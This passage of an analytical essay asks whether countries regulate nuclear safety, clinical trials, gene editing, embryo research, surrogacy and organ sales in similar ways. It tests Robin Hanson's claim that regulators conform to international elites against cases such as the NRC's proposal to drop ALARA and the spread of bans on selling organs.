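The same comments quote a possible answer from MacKerron's *Nuclear costs* (1992). He argues that because people everywhere worry about nuclear safety, there is a "powerful international demonstration and ratcheting effect". When countries use similar reactors, each comes under pressure to match the minimum standards that people think apply elsewhere. If the country that invented the technology keeps tightening its rules, other governments find it hard to defend laxer ones. MacKerron thinks American regulation in the 1970s therefore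 strongly influenced how light-water reactors, the most common type, were designed throughout the world.

His mechanism resembles Hanson's but doesn't need a community of elites. A Mexican minister would only have to expect to be asked why Mexicans deserve less protection than Texans. The mechanism also pushes only toward stricter rules, because nobody has to justify being stricter than the Americans. The Mexican case is not a clean test, though, because Mexico also lacked the suppliers and trained staff for a large nuclear industry, and the two reactors it built are of American design.

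Countries developed different kinds of reactors, which limits how far the effect could reach. Canada developed heavy-water reactors, Britain built gas-cooled ones, and the Soviet Union exported its own designs. American rules had the most influence in countries that bought or adapted American reactors, where the rules may have arrived as part of the design. A country that buys a finished design gets much of its safety equipment with it, whether or not its officials care what foreign regulators think.

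Construction costs offer another test, because they should have risen everywhere if American rules had made reactors more complicated everywhere. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke finds that costs rose dramatically in the United States, while several other countries avoided a similar increase. He concludes that policy choices caused the American increase. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reached a similar view in 2016, after collecting the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They found steep increases in the United States, milder ones in France, and falling costs in South Korea.

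Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected to that study on several grounds. It used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest on money borrowed during construction and so omit much of the cost of delays. They also thought it misleading to include early experimental and demonstration reactors, whose high costs make later increases look smaller. The objection about interest matters for comparing absolute costs, but it lends less support to the idea that costs rose uniformly worldwide. South Korea generally built its reactors faster than the United States did, so adding interest would probably widen the gap between them.

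MacKerron blamed stricter regulation for rising costs, but he also observed that nuclear power had performed badly as a new investment everywhere except Japan and Korea. Both countries had built reactors derived from American designs. This could be consistent with his ratchet if safety features spread abroad but the American way of enforcing them did not. A requirement costs less when the builder knows it before starting and repeats the same design than when a regulator adds it halfway through construction. The cost figures can't confirm this explanation, since wages and project management also differ between countries. Testing the ratchet directly would require comparing each country's design requirements over several decades.

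### How regulators approve a design

British and American regulators have traditionally required different things of a company that wants to build a reactor. American rules specify in detail what a plant must have. British law sets a goal, that the operator reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the operator has to argue in a document called a safety case that its design achieves this. The documents for two equally safe reactors could therefore differ considerably between the two countries.

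The American approach has moved towards the British one. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a new licensing route for advanced reactors, Part 53. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that the route relies on estimates of how likely different accidents are. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* calls it the first new licensing framework since 1989. The older rules suited large water-cooled reactors, and companies now want approval for other kinds. The need to license these could have pushed the NRC in the same direction even if it had never looked at Britain.

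Regulators talk to each other about particular designs. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators issued a joint statement about the EPR, a large French-designed reactor that all three were assessing. They agreed that its safety systems were not independent enough of its ordinary controls, and expected the solutions in each country to be similar but not necessarily identical. As is typical of the field, they shared a technical judgement quickly and openly, but each kept the final decision. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the state where a reactor stands is responsible for its safety, so an approval in one country doesn't carry over to another.

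### Whether to have reactors at all

Countries differ most on whether to use nuclear power at all. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down. Governments reacted very differently to the same accident. Germany closed eight reactors within months and its last three in 2023. Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power. Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, then began restarting some in 2015 under a new regulator. China stopped approving new plants for more than a year, then resumed a very large building programme. The United Arab Emirates began building its first nuclear power station in 2012.

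The technical response was far more uniform. European Union countries used common criteria to test whether their reactors could withstand earthquakes, floods and loss of power. Germany and France could agree on how to assess a plant's flood safety while disagreeing about whether to keep it running.

This pattern is a problem for Hanson's view that elites prevail on morally charged subjects and specialists on dull ones. The dose limits fit what he expects of specialists. But whether to use nuclear power is among the most emotive questions about energy, and countries decided it differently. If a worldwide elite shared an opinion on it, that opinion was not strong enough to make Germany and China act alike.

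Hanson could reply that even the countries that kept nuclear power did not try to make it cheap by regulating it lightly, which is the option he found missing. This is partly convincing, because the countries with the most ambitious programmes still belong to the Convention and use the same basic principles of radiation protection. But it narrows the claim to shared minimum safety standards, which MacKerron's ratchet could produce without any agreement among elites.

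### The United States breaks with ALARA

The United States is now trying to loosen one of the shared principles. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its regulations. The order required the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The Energy Department, which regulates some reactors itself, removed ALARA from its rules first, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter AIP *FYI*.

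In July 2026 the NRC also proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations, while keeping the existing dose limits. Operators would have to take specified precautions as doses pass set levels, instead of having a general duty to reduce doses. The NRC argues that ALARA had lost its emphasis on what is reasonable because companies came to feel they had to make any possible reduction. It says that many spend far more to avoid a given dose than is worthwhile under its own guidance. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

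The NRC kept the linear model despite the order's criticism because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also cited an analysis suggesting that if a harmless dose exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, well below the 50 mSv that workers may receive in a year. The 50 mSv limit therefore can't by itself guarantee that workers are safe from cancer. Even under pressure from the president, the agency kept to the international consensus on the science and departed only from the usual way of applying it.

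Sources disagree about how much the proposal would change in practice. The NRC says existing radiation programmes would comply and no company would have to alter its methods. It estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which is little compared with the billions that a new power station costs, though the estimate does not count every benefit. If the estimate is roughly right, ALARA accounts for little of the high price of American nuclear power. Others expect larger effects on health. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. The proposal would let operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases, and according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, it would also raise dose limits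 for the material that plants release.

The NRC argues that it is still keeping the country's international promises, even though Article 15 of the Convention contains the phrase it wants to delete. It says the new system satisfies the IAEA's description of optimization, and therefore the treaty. This is nearly the reverse of Eastern Europe's unenforced pollution limits, because the NRC would drop the words while saying that it will preserve their original purpose. Treaty obligations give the NRC a legal reason to say this, so its argument is poor evidence that it fears foreign disapproval.

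Its stated reasons for urgency include global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as artificial intelligence. Hanson had expected rivalry between countries to produce this kind of experiment decades ago. It has now begun in the country whose rules, according to MacKerron, had led every other country to tighten theirs.

Other countries have had little to copy so far. In March 2026 the NRC still expected to finish its new rules by the order's deadline of 23 November, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline (2026) put the final radiation rule at 17 February 2027. There is no clear sign yet that any other country is removing ALARA from its law.

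Events after that date should help to distinguish between the explanations. If standards only ratchet upwards, other countries will keep ALARA whatever the Americans do. If regulators follow the ICRP, they will wait for it to change its advice, as most did with the limit for workers. Countries that want to learn from the American experiment will need several years of data on doses and costs. A government that dropped ALARA in 2027 could not have such data, so it would be acting on its own view of the science or on the American example alone.

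## Do countries apply the same rules of medical ethics?

Doctors who test treatments on people work under much the same basic rules almost everywhere. They must get each volunteer's informed consent, and an independent committee must approve the study before it starts. Hanson lists medical experiments among the fields where regulators conform. However, commerce is enough to explain much of the uniformity in drug trials, even without social pressure. Countries don't agree at all on some other questions of medical ethics.

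### From Nuremberg to good clinical practice

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for a permissible experiment, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent. This list, the Nuremberg Code, bound no government, but later authors built on it. In the 1970s a US commission wrote the Belmont Report. *Science Is the Thing* (2025), a paper on American ethics committees, describes the report as a synthesis of the ten conditions. The report's three principles are respect for a person's own decisions, a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, and fairness in who may take part.

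The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted its own principles in 1964 as the Declaration of Helsinki. Since 1975 the Declaration has also called for review by an independent committee. According to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, people from 19 countries, including Brazil, China and Nigeria, worked on the latest revision, and 110 partners commented on drafts. The association adopted the revision unanimously in October 2024, and the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, welcomed it in its *Statement on the revision of the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). This process comes close to the worldwide conversation that Hanson describes, although the participants were mostly doctors and the Declaration isn't law.

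Drug regulators wrote a more detailed standard. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline on good clinical practice, known as E6, sets out who must do what in a trial, from obtaining consent to checking records and reporting injuries. The latest version took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. A further annex, on trials that depart from the usual hospital format, follows in January 2027.

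The Declaration and the guideline have been competing standards in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to accept a foreign trial only if it had followed the 1989 version of the Declaration or local law, whichever protected people better. In 2008 it replaced this condition with a requirement to follow good clinical practice. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) gives two main reasons. The FDA had no control over a text that a doctors' association could rewrite at any time, and it objected to the 2000 version, which allowed placebos only where no proven treatment existed. The FDA thought this conflicted with the American legal standard for evidence that a drug works.

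Critics replied that medical associations from 82 countries supported the Declaration, while regulators and drug companies from a few rich countries had produced the guideline. One critic warned that every other country would now drop the Declaration too, but the European Union still expects trials abroad to follow both documents. So an influential regulator abandoned the best-known text in its field despite public objections and faced no obvious punishment. But practice diverged little, because good clinical practice also requires consent and committee review.

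### How one standard follows a drug across borders

Suppose a company tests a heart drug on 3,000 patients in Brazil, India, Poland and the United States, and hopes to sell it in America and Europe.

1. The FDA will normally count the foreign results only if the researchers followed good clinical practice, and if its inspectors can check the data on site.
2. The European Union will count trials from elsewhere only if they met ethical principles equivalent to its own, as EMA's *Clinical trials in human medicines* explains.
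3. Both authorities judge the combined results, so a careless hospital endangers the whole application. If an authority threw out 600 of the 3,000 patients, the statistical uncertainty in the result would grow by about 12% (√(3,000 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 1.12), which might be enough to hide a real benefit.
4. The company therefore writes one protocol that satisfies the stricter authority on each point, and makes every hospital follow it.
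5. Hospitals that want the work set up committees and train their staff, even if local law doesn't require it. Governments that want to attract trials then have a reason to write the same requirements into law.

The third step relies on an explicit threat. Manufacturing Chemist's *EMA lays down standards for non-EU clinical trials* quotes an EMA paper warning that poor practice with a significant effect on patients or data "will result in rejection of data". The American and European authorities can make the company fear losing its results because they control access to large markets, so nobody in this chain has to care what foreign colleagues think.

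Regulators elsewhere have another reason to adopt the standard. According to SBE News (2025), a Nigerian outlet, a national regulator must implement the E6 guideline before it can join the ICH, which admitted Nigeria and South Africa in November 2025. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) reports that the council had 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026. A regulator may want membership for influence over future guidelines or for prestige, and membership figures don't show which.

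The commercial route affects only research that somebody will submit to a foreign authority, yet many countries also regulate psychologists' questionnaires and local studies of surgical techniques. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) lists laws, regulations and guidelines on research with people in its *International Compilation of Human Research Standards*. The list covers 131 countries, about two thirds of the world's states, up from 107 in OHRP's *2014 Edition of International Compilation of Human Research Standards Now Available* (2013). The increase probably overstates how fast the rules spread, because OHRP invites readers to send in countries it has missed. Still, market access alone can't explain rules for research that no foreign authority will see. Governments may have extended rules written for drug trials to all other research, or copied a model they considered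 respectable.

### What the committees do

Two countries can both require committee review and still get very different decisions from it, since committees disagree even within a single country. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues describe submitting the same study to committees at 43 American veterans' clinics, all working under the same federal regulations. The study involved no experimental treatment. One committee exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 demanded a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

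American committees have also grown stricter for domestic reasons. Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* summarizes the history in Simon Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill*. In Whitney's account, the committees worked well for almost 25 years after they were created around 1974. Then federal officials halted research at Johns Hopkins University, where a patient had died in an asthma study, and at a dozen or so other centres, often over trivial infractions. Frightened institutions hired administrators to make sure nobody could fault them again. One committee wanted patients having a heart attack to read a four-page consent form. Fear of blame mattered here, as Hanson would expect, but the blame came from members of Congress and federal officials, not foreign peers.

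Foreign requirements can also produce records of ethical reviews that never took place. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children in Kano, Nigeria. The *Washington Post* reported in 2001 that the letter recording the trial's ethical approval was backdated, and that the hospital had no ethics committee at the time. The FDA's rule now requires companies to give the committee's name and address, and to keep records of its members' qualifications.

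### Infecting volunteers with COVID-19

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease to study it or test a vaccine. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed doing this with COVID-19, using healthy adults aged about 20 to 45 who were already at substantial risk of catching the virus. A preliminary study would find a dose that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. Researchers would then give some volunteers a vaccine and others a placebo and expose them all to the virus, so they wouldn't have to wait for thousands of people to encounter it in daily life. Many bioethicists thought the risk to volunteers was too high. In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson wrote that such trials had been "rejected everywhere", and that governments had not allowed even small experiments.

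The British government was already preparing a COVID-19 human challenge trial. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* records that its vaccine task force commissioned the programme in 2020. Between March and July 2021, 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 entered the study, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. Doctors screened them for anything that might make the disease severe, then put a small dose of the virus into their noses. The volunteers stayed in isolation for at least 14 days and returned for checks over the following year. The trial was open-label, meaning everyone knew what the volunteers were receiving. A specialist national ethics committee approved it, as *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* notes. A second British study, reported in *Safety,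 tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), infected people who already had antibodies.

Hanson was therefore wrong to say "everywhere", but he was close to right about the use he cared about, which was getting a vaccine sooner. No country used a challenge trial to speed up the arrival of its first COVID-19 vaccine. Britain had been vaccinating its population for three months when the first volunteer entered the study, which was designed to find a suitable dose and observe the infection. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* describes it as the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic.

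Other governments may have held back because they feared deviating, but practical obstacles may also have deterred them. Researchers had to manufacture a pure dose of virus, find a secure clinic and complete the preliminary study before they could test anything. By then, ordinary vaccine trials had finished, partly because the virus was spreading so fast. The British researchers followed the World Health Organization's published conditions for conducting such a trial ethically, so Britain did not have to defy an international rule.

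### Cloning and inherited gene editing

Hanson's example of cloning holds only for reproductive cloning, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. Governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning incompatible with human dignity, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it to protect research. Both also opposed cloning babies, but almost nobody stood to lose from a ban on that.

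National policies on gene editing follow the same pattern. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. Of these 96 countries, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Twenty-three countries prohibited editing embryos purely for laboratory research, 11 explicitly permitted it, and most had no specific policy on it.

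Some of the 75 prohibitions come from treaty law. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which bars genetic changes intended to pass to descendants. Britain and Germany never signed the convention but prohibit the practice anyway. In the United States, Congress uses its annual budget law to stop the FDA from considering applications for trials that involve edited embryos. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) stresses that values and regulations differ widely around the world, and warns of gaps that clinics could exploit. This is compatible with the survey's count, because countries can prohibit the same act through very different laws, some of them weak.

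China had some of the weaker rules on editing human embryos. Its guidelines already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo when the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had done so. He had altered the CCR5 gene to try to protect children from HIV, and twin girls had been born. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes wide condemnation in China and abroad. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine without a licence, since no criminal law covered what he had done. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* traces the changes that followed. In 2020 China adopted a civil code that requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. An amendment to its criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime in serious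 cases to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

Of all the cases in medical ethics, this one fits Hanson's account best. An identifiable community had been discussing heritable editing intensively. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, counted 61 ethics statements on it within three years, before He's announcement. One member of that community conspicuously broke ranks, his peers condemned him, and his government tightened the law. But a government indifferent to foreign opinion might also have tightened the law after a domestic scandal that exposed three children to unknown risks (the third was born in 2019). Leading Chinese ethicists were also demanding reform in the journal *Nature*.

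The specialists also disagreed about what should come next. The organizers of the summit where He Jiankui spoke called trials too risky for now, but wanted scientists to define a responsible path towards them. Other prominent researchers asked for a moratorium. Both groups objected that the technique wasn't safe, a conclusion any government could have reached alone.

South Africa appears to have departed from the consensus. In 2024 its health department issued new research ethics guidelines that set conditions for research on heritable editing. Baylis and Katie Hasson, who co-wrote the survey, read them as making South Africa the first country to permit editing to create children. South African lawyers disagree about whether the country's National Health Act already prohibits it. The Act forbids manipulating the genetic material of embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a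 human being", and it is unclear whether that phrase limits the whole prohibition. The apparent change took only a few paragraphs and drew little attention at first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators watch one another closely.

### The 14-day limit

Many countries that allow research on human embryos forbid scientists to keep them alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. An American government board proposed this limit in 1979. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Australia, Canada and Sweden also put it into law, and China put it into guidelines. Germany prohibits research that destroys embryos. The United States has no 14-day limit in federal law, but it denies federal money to research that destroys embryos.

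The 14-day limit has some basis in biology. At about that age, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. After this the embryo can no longer split into twins. But a government could also defend an earlier limit, or a later one at the first signs of a nervous system. When so many governments choose the same day anyway, they have probably been copying. They could do this without being pressured, because a legislator who must draw a line somewhere can avoid a lot of argument by using one that a respected committee has already defended.

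For decades the limit also didn't hold scientists back, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for about 13 days, and both stopped because of the rule. Specialists began to reconsider the limit soon afterwards. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024, though neither could change the law. Specialists led this movement, and the subject certainly stirs moral feelings. Hanson would expect elite opinion to overrule the specialists, so whether the two parliaments adopt the 28-day proposals is a fair test of his view.

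### Assisted dying and surrogacy

National laws on assisted dying differ far more. Swiss law has allowed people to assist a suicide since 1942 if their motives aren't selfish. The Netherlands and Belgium legalized euthanasia, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, in 2002. Canada followed in 2016, and Spain and New Zealand in 2021. Most countries still treat both practices as crimes.

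Countries disagree just as sharply about surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for other people to raise. California and Ukraine let the intended parents pay her. Britain allows surrogacy but limits payment to reasonable expenses, and France and Germany prohibit surrogacy altogether. Laws are also changing in opposite directions. In 2021, New York's law permitting paid surrogacy took effect, and India's parliament banned paid surrogacy.

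These subjects provoke strong feelings, but so do cloning and gene editing, so moral intensity can't explain the difference between them. This is a problem for Hanson, who expects elites to impose a common answer on such questions. The need for foreign acceptance is a better explanation for drug trials, since a new heart drug requires approval in Washington while a Dutch patient's death does not. But it can't explain the agreement on cloning, which would survive even if no country recognized another's rules.

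The political risk of a ban explains more of the pattern. Few people have ever had reason to want a cloned or gene-edited child, so governments could ban both without disappointing many voters. But every country has dying patients and people who can't carry a pregnancy. Some of them campaign against laws banning assisted dying or surrogacy while religious groups defend those laws, and the outcome depends on each country's voters and courts. If this explanation is right, agreement on gene editing should weaken once the technique is safe enough for prospective parents to demand it. The theory doesn't easily explain why nearly every country bans paying for organs, since patients who need a kidney also exist everywhere.

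Who decides may also matter. Legislatures, judges and voters have settled most laws on assisted dying, while agencies and expert committees have more influence over research. Hanson could therefore limit his claim to regulators, but he would have to explain why the elites who supposedly direct regulators have so little influence over judges and legislators, many of whom went to the same universities.

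Differences over assisted dying might also be temporary. Countries differ most while a rule is spreading, as they did over lead in petrol, and the number that allow assisted dying has grown steadily since 2002. Surrogacy laws show no similar trend. Governments that object to another country's surrogacy law have mostly acted against their own citizens. In 2024 Italy made it a crime for Italians to use a surrogate abroad, with up to two years in prison for the intended parents, but this did not change the law in places that allow surrogacy, such as California.

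## Why is selling organs banned almost everywhere?

A ban on paying for kidneys hurts some patients in every country. People can stay healthy with one kidney, but too few donate to help everyone whose kidneys fail. The others depend on dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood, and many die waiting for a transplant. Even so, only Iran has a legal market. The history of the bans helps show whether governments were reacting to scandals at home, to pressure from abroad or to their own surgeons.

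### How the bans spread

The United States banned organ sales after a domestic scandal, at a time when there was no international standard to copy. The country's first law on organ donation, in 1968, did not mention payment. In 1983 H. Barry Jacobs, a Virginia doctor who had lost his licence, founded a company to buy kidneys from living people. The controversy led Congress to pass the National Organ Transplant Act a year later (Albertsen 2025, *Ending the organ trade*). The Act forbids giving "valuable consideration" for an organ but allows reasonable payments for a donor's travel, housing and lost wages (Williams, Reyes-Akinbileje and Swendiman 2008, *Living Organ Donation and Valuable Consideration*).

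Scandals also influenced the first international standard. People had advertised kidneys in newspapers, and Turkish farmers had sold theirs in London, which led Britain to ban the trade in 1989. The member governments of the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on guiding principles in 1987, endorsed them in 1991 and updated them in 2010. The principles call on every country to ban organ sales but are not binding. According to *The Global Role of Kidney Transplantation*, almost all countries with transplant programmes wrote the ban into their own law, and so did some without an active programme. The countries without one seem most likely to have copied the ban, since they had no scandals in their own hospitals, though some may have wanted to protect their citizens from foreign brokers.

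India banned the organ trade in 1994, after more than a decade as its centre, and buyers went to Pakistan instead. *Pakistan Abolishes Kidney Market and Ushers in a New Era* (Rizvi, Naqvi and colleagues, 2010) estimates that by 2007 surgeons there performed 2,500 transplants a year, 1,500 of them on foreigners. A foreign patient paid $20,000 to $30,000, and middlemen kept most of it. Bans can therefore spread without social pressure, because each country that closes its market sends buyers to the countries whose markets are still open.

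Pakistani doctors led the campaign for Pakistan's ban on organ sales, with help from foreign organizations, and also led the opposition to it. Rizvi and colleagues work at a Karachi hospital that led the campaign. A transplant bill had been stuck in committees since the early 1990s. The hospital surveyed people who had sold kidneys and held seminars with the WHO and the Transplantation Society, the international association of transplant professionals. Journalists took up the cause, the Supreme Court intervened on its own initiative, and the government issued a ban in November 2007. Doctors who performed paid transplants then lobbied for an amendment and petitioned a religious court, but lost both times. In 2010 both houses of parliament voted unanimously to make the ban permanent.

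The Philippine government first tried regulation. In March 2008 its health secretary signed an order creating a board to oversee kidney donations. In *DoH Order*, Makilan (2008) reported a health group's warning that the order would virtually legalize the trade. The Philippine Society of Nephrology (2008), the country's association of kidney specialists, demanded that the government revoke the order and stop foreigners from receiving Filipinos' kidneys. The secretary announced a ban on sales to foreigners later that year. "They feast on our poverty," he said, according to Gulf News' *Philippines bans sale of organs to foreigners*. The number of foreigners receiving transplants in the country fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011.

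Transplant professionals wrote their own international standard at a summit in Istanbul that began on 30 April 2008. The current version, the Declaration of Istanbul Custodian Group's *The Declaration of Istanbul on Organ Trafficking and Transplant Tourism* (2018), requires donation to be "financially neutral", so that donors neither lose nor gain money. More than 135 medical societies and government bodies have endorsed the Declaration. Albertsen notes that people often credit it with the laws in Pakistan and the Philippines, but Pakistan's first ban came five months before the summit, and the Philippine specialists made their demands a month before it. The Declaration could still have influenced later measures, such as a 2010 order of the Philippine Department of Health that commits the department to the Declaration and the WHO principles and prohibits all buying and selling of kidneys.

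Binding international law on trafficking came last, in March 2015, when the Council of Europe opened for signature a convention that requires its members to treat organ trafficking as a crime. Most countries already had bans by then, so the treaty can't explain why their laws had converged.

The bans are also more uniform than their enforcement. Albertsen cites a 2007 estimate that one in ten kidney transplants worldwide involved an illegal payment. *Development of Solid Organ Transplantation in Syria* reports that the Declaration put "intense pressure on countries" to act, but that people still sell kidneys in Syria's public hospitals.

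### How surgeons punished their Chinese colleagues

Transplant surgeons can punish one another in ways most regulators can't, because they control who trains at the leading hospitals, speaks at congresses and publishes in the journals. They used this power against China, where most organs came from executed prisoners and some hospitals advertised to foreign patients. China's vice minister of health, Huang Jiefu, admitted the practice in 2005. *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* (Allison, Caplan and colleagues, 2015) reports that up to 95% of the country's transplants used organs from executed prisoners.

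The Transplantation Society had condemned this since the 1990s, and now it wrote specific rules. Tibell (2007), who chaired its ethics committee, sets them out in *The Transplantation Society's Policy on Interactions With China*. The society denied membership to anyone who obtained or transplanted prisoners' organs. It refused conference presentations that used data from recipients of these organs, and told members not to collaborate on such studies. Members could train Chinese doctors only if the trainees agreed to follow the society's standards for the rest of their careers. Chinese doctors could still attend the society's meetings, because it wanted to keep a dialogue open. Major journals also refused Chinese authors' papers, according to *Nobel Peace Prize nomination for Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting (DAFOH)*.

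In 2007 China's government banned organ trading, required written consent from donors and cut the number of transplant hospitals from more than 600 to 164. In 2013, 38 hospitals promised to stop using prisoners' organs, and in December 2014 Huang announced that from January all organs would come from voluntary donors. By 2018 the society had relented. The South China Morning Post's *Once banned, Chinese scientists now at heart of organ transplant conference* reports that 150 Chinese experts took part in its congress in Madrid, where some former critics endorsed China's system.

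Allison and colleagues think China mostly changed its vocabulary. The 2014 announcement altered no law, and prisoners on death row could still donate, according to officials, who counted the organs as a voluntary donation from a citizen if the prisoner consented. The society's standard rules out such donations because nobody can be sure a condemned prisoner consents freely.

In this case foreign peers punished deviation, which Hanson's stronger claim requires and which mostly didn't happen in the nuclear and drug cases. It is less certain that the punishment caused the reforms, because Huang's admission came before the detailed rules and China had other reasons to improve its image before the 2008 Olympics. The punishment also came from specialists and fell on other doctors, who then had a reason to press their own government for change. Hanson, however, expects a wider elite to take control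 of a subject this morally charged.

### Do the laws follow public opinion?

Perhaps governments simply ban what their citizens dislike. Economists call a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others think nobody should be allowed to. In *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, Roth and Wang (2020) asked 2,225 people across four countries, with at least about 500 in each, whether three such transactions should be legal.

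Their surrogacy and prostitution questions involved payment, but their kidney question was about an exchange, not a sale. James needs a kidney and his wife Erica wants to give him one, but hers is incompatible. A couple in the Philippines have the same problem and can't afford a transplant. Each wife gives a kidney to the other's husband, and James's insurer pays for both operations with the money it saves on his dialysis. Supporters call this global kidney exchange.

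| | Germany | Spain | Philippines | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global kidney exchange | Banned, majority in favour | Banned, majority in favour | Legal, majority in favour | Legal, majority in favour |
| Surrogacy | Banned, majority in favour | Banned, majority in favour | Legal, majority in favour | Legal, majority in favour |
| Prostitution | Legal, majority in favour | Legal, about evenly split | Banned, majority not in favour | Banned, majority not in favour |

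At least three quarters of respondents in every country favoured kidney exchange, including in Germany and Spain, which ban it. Supporters in both countries were also more likely than opponents to feel strongly about it, by 80% to 63% in Germany and 74% to 60% in Spain, so a passionate minority doesn't explain the bans. Younger people were no more favourable than older ones, so the laws are probably not left over from a time when the public disapproved.

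Public support for each transaction was 11 to 19 percentage points higher where it was legal, after Roth and Wang accounted for age, income, religion and other differences. This could mean that laws partly follow opinion, or that people come to accept the law they live under. But Roth and Wang conclude that one should look for the source of the bans in smaller groups with professional or religious interests. For kidney exchange, they point to members of the transplant establishment in Spain and elsewhere, who likened it to organ trafficking.

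Roth helped design kidney exchange and promotes the international version, so he has a stake in this conclusion. The survey also described the exchange sympathetically, and its Philippine sample was much younger than the country's population. Its main limitation here is that it doesn't show whether the public would accept kidney sales. Elías, Lacetera and Macis asked 2,666 Americans about this in 2019 and found them polarized. Many supported or opposed paying donors regardless of how many transplants it produced, while about 18% would switch to supporting payment if it produced enough. Respondents particularly disliked having patients pay donors directly. American law on kidney sales may therefore be closer to public opinion than German law on kidney exchange is.

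### Paid plasma

Countries have not converged on whether to allow payment for blood plasma, although people object to it on moral grounds similar to those against selling organs. Companies turn plasma, the liquid part of blood, into medicines for people with weak immune systems or bleeding disorders. The United States, Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic allow payment to donors, while France, Britain and Australia rely on unpaid ones. The WHO's member governments have favoured unpaid blood donation since 1975, before they took any position on kidneys, so an official international norm was evidently not enough to make rich countries conform.

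Countries that forbid paying plasma donors can still treat their patients because they rely on countries that do pay. American donors supply well over half of the plasma that the world's manufacturers use, and France, Britain and Australia all import medicines made from foreign plasma. For about two decades Britain used none of its own plasma for these medicines, for fear of spreading the human form of mad cow disease.

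Kidneys differ from plasma in practical ways. The body replaces lost plasma within days but never regrows a kidney, so selling a kidney is much riskier. Manufacturers can freeze and ship plasma, whereas a patient who buys a kidney abroad usually has to travel to the seller and find a surgeon willing to operate. Surgeons who oppose the trade can therefore obstruct it, but they have no similar power over plasma companies. An established industry also defends paid plasma, while kidney sales had little organized support in most countries when governments banned them.

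### How Iran pays for kidneys

Iran introduced its system in 1988, at the end of the war with Iraq. *How a compensated kidney donation program facilitates the sale of human organs* traces the system to a shortage of dialysis equipment, worsened by war and sanctions. A patient with no relative willing to donate registers with the local branch of the Kidney Foundation, a charity run by volunteers. Would-be sellers undergo medical tests and provide notarized consent from themselves and their families. The foundation matches patients with sellers by blood and tissue type, and each pair then agrees on a price. Surgeons at university hospitals do the transplant and take no share of the payment. Foreigners can't buy kidneys from Iranians.

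Moeindarbari and Feizi (2022), in *Kidneys for Sale*, collected records of 436 pairs in Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, from 2011 to 2018.

| Who pays | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Official minimum price | 97.9 million rials on average (about $3,200) |
| Patient | Extra sum agreed with the seller | 36.6 million rials on average (about $1,200) |
| Government | A reward called the "gift of altruism" | 10 million rials, unchanged for decades |
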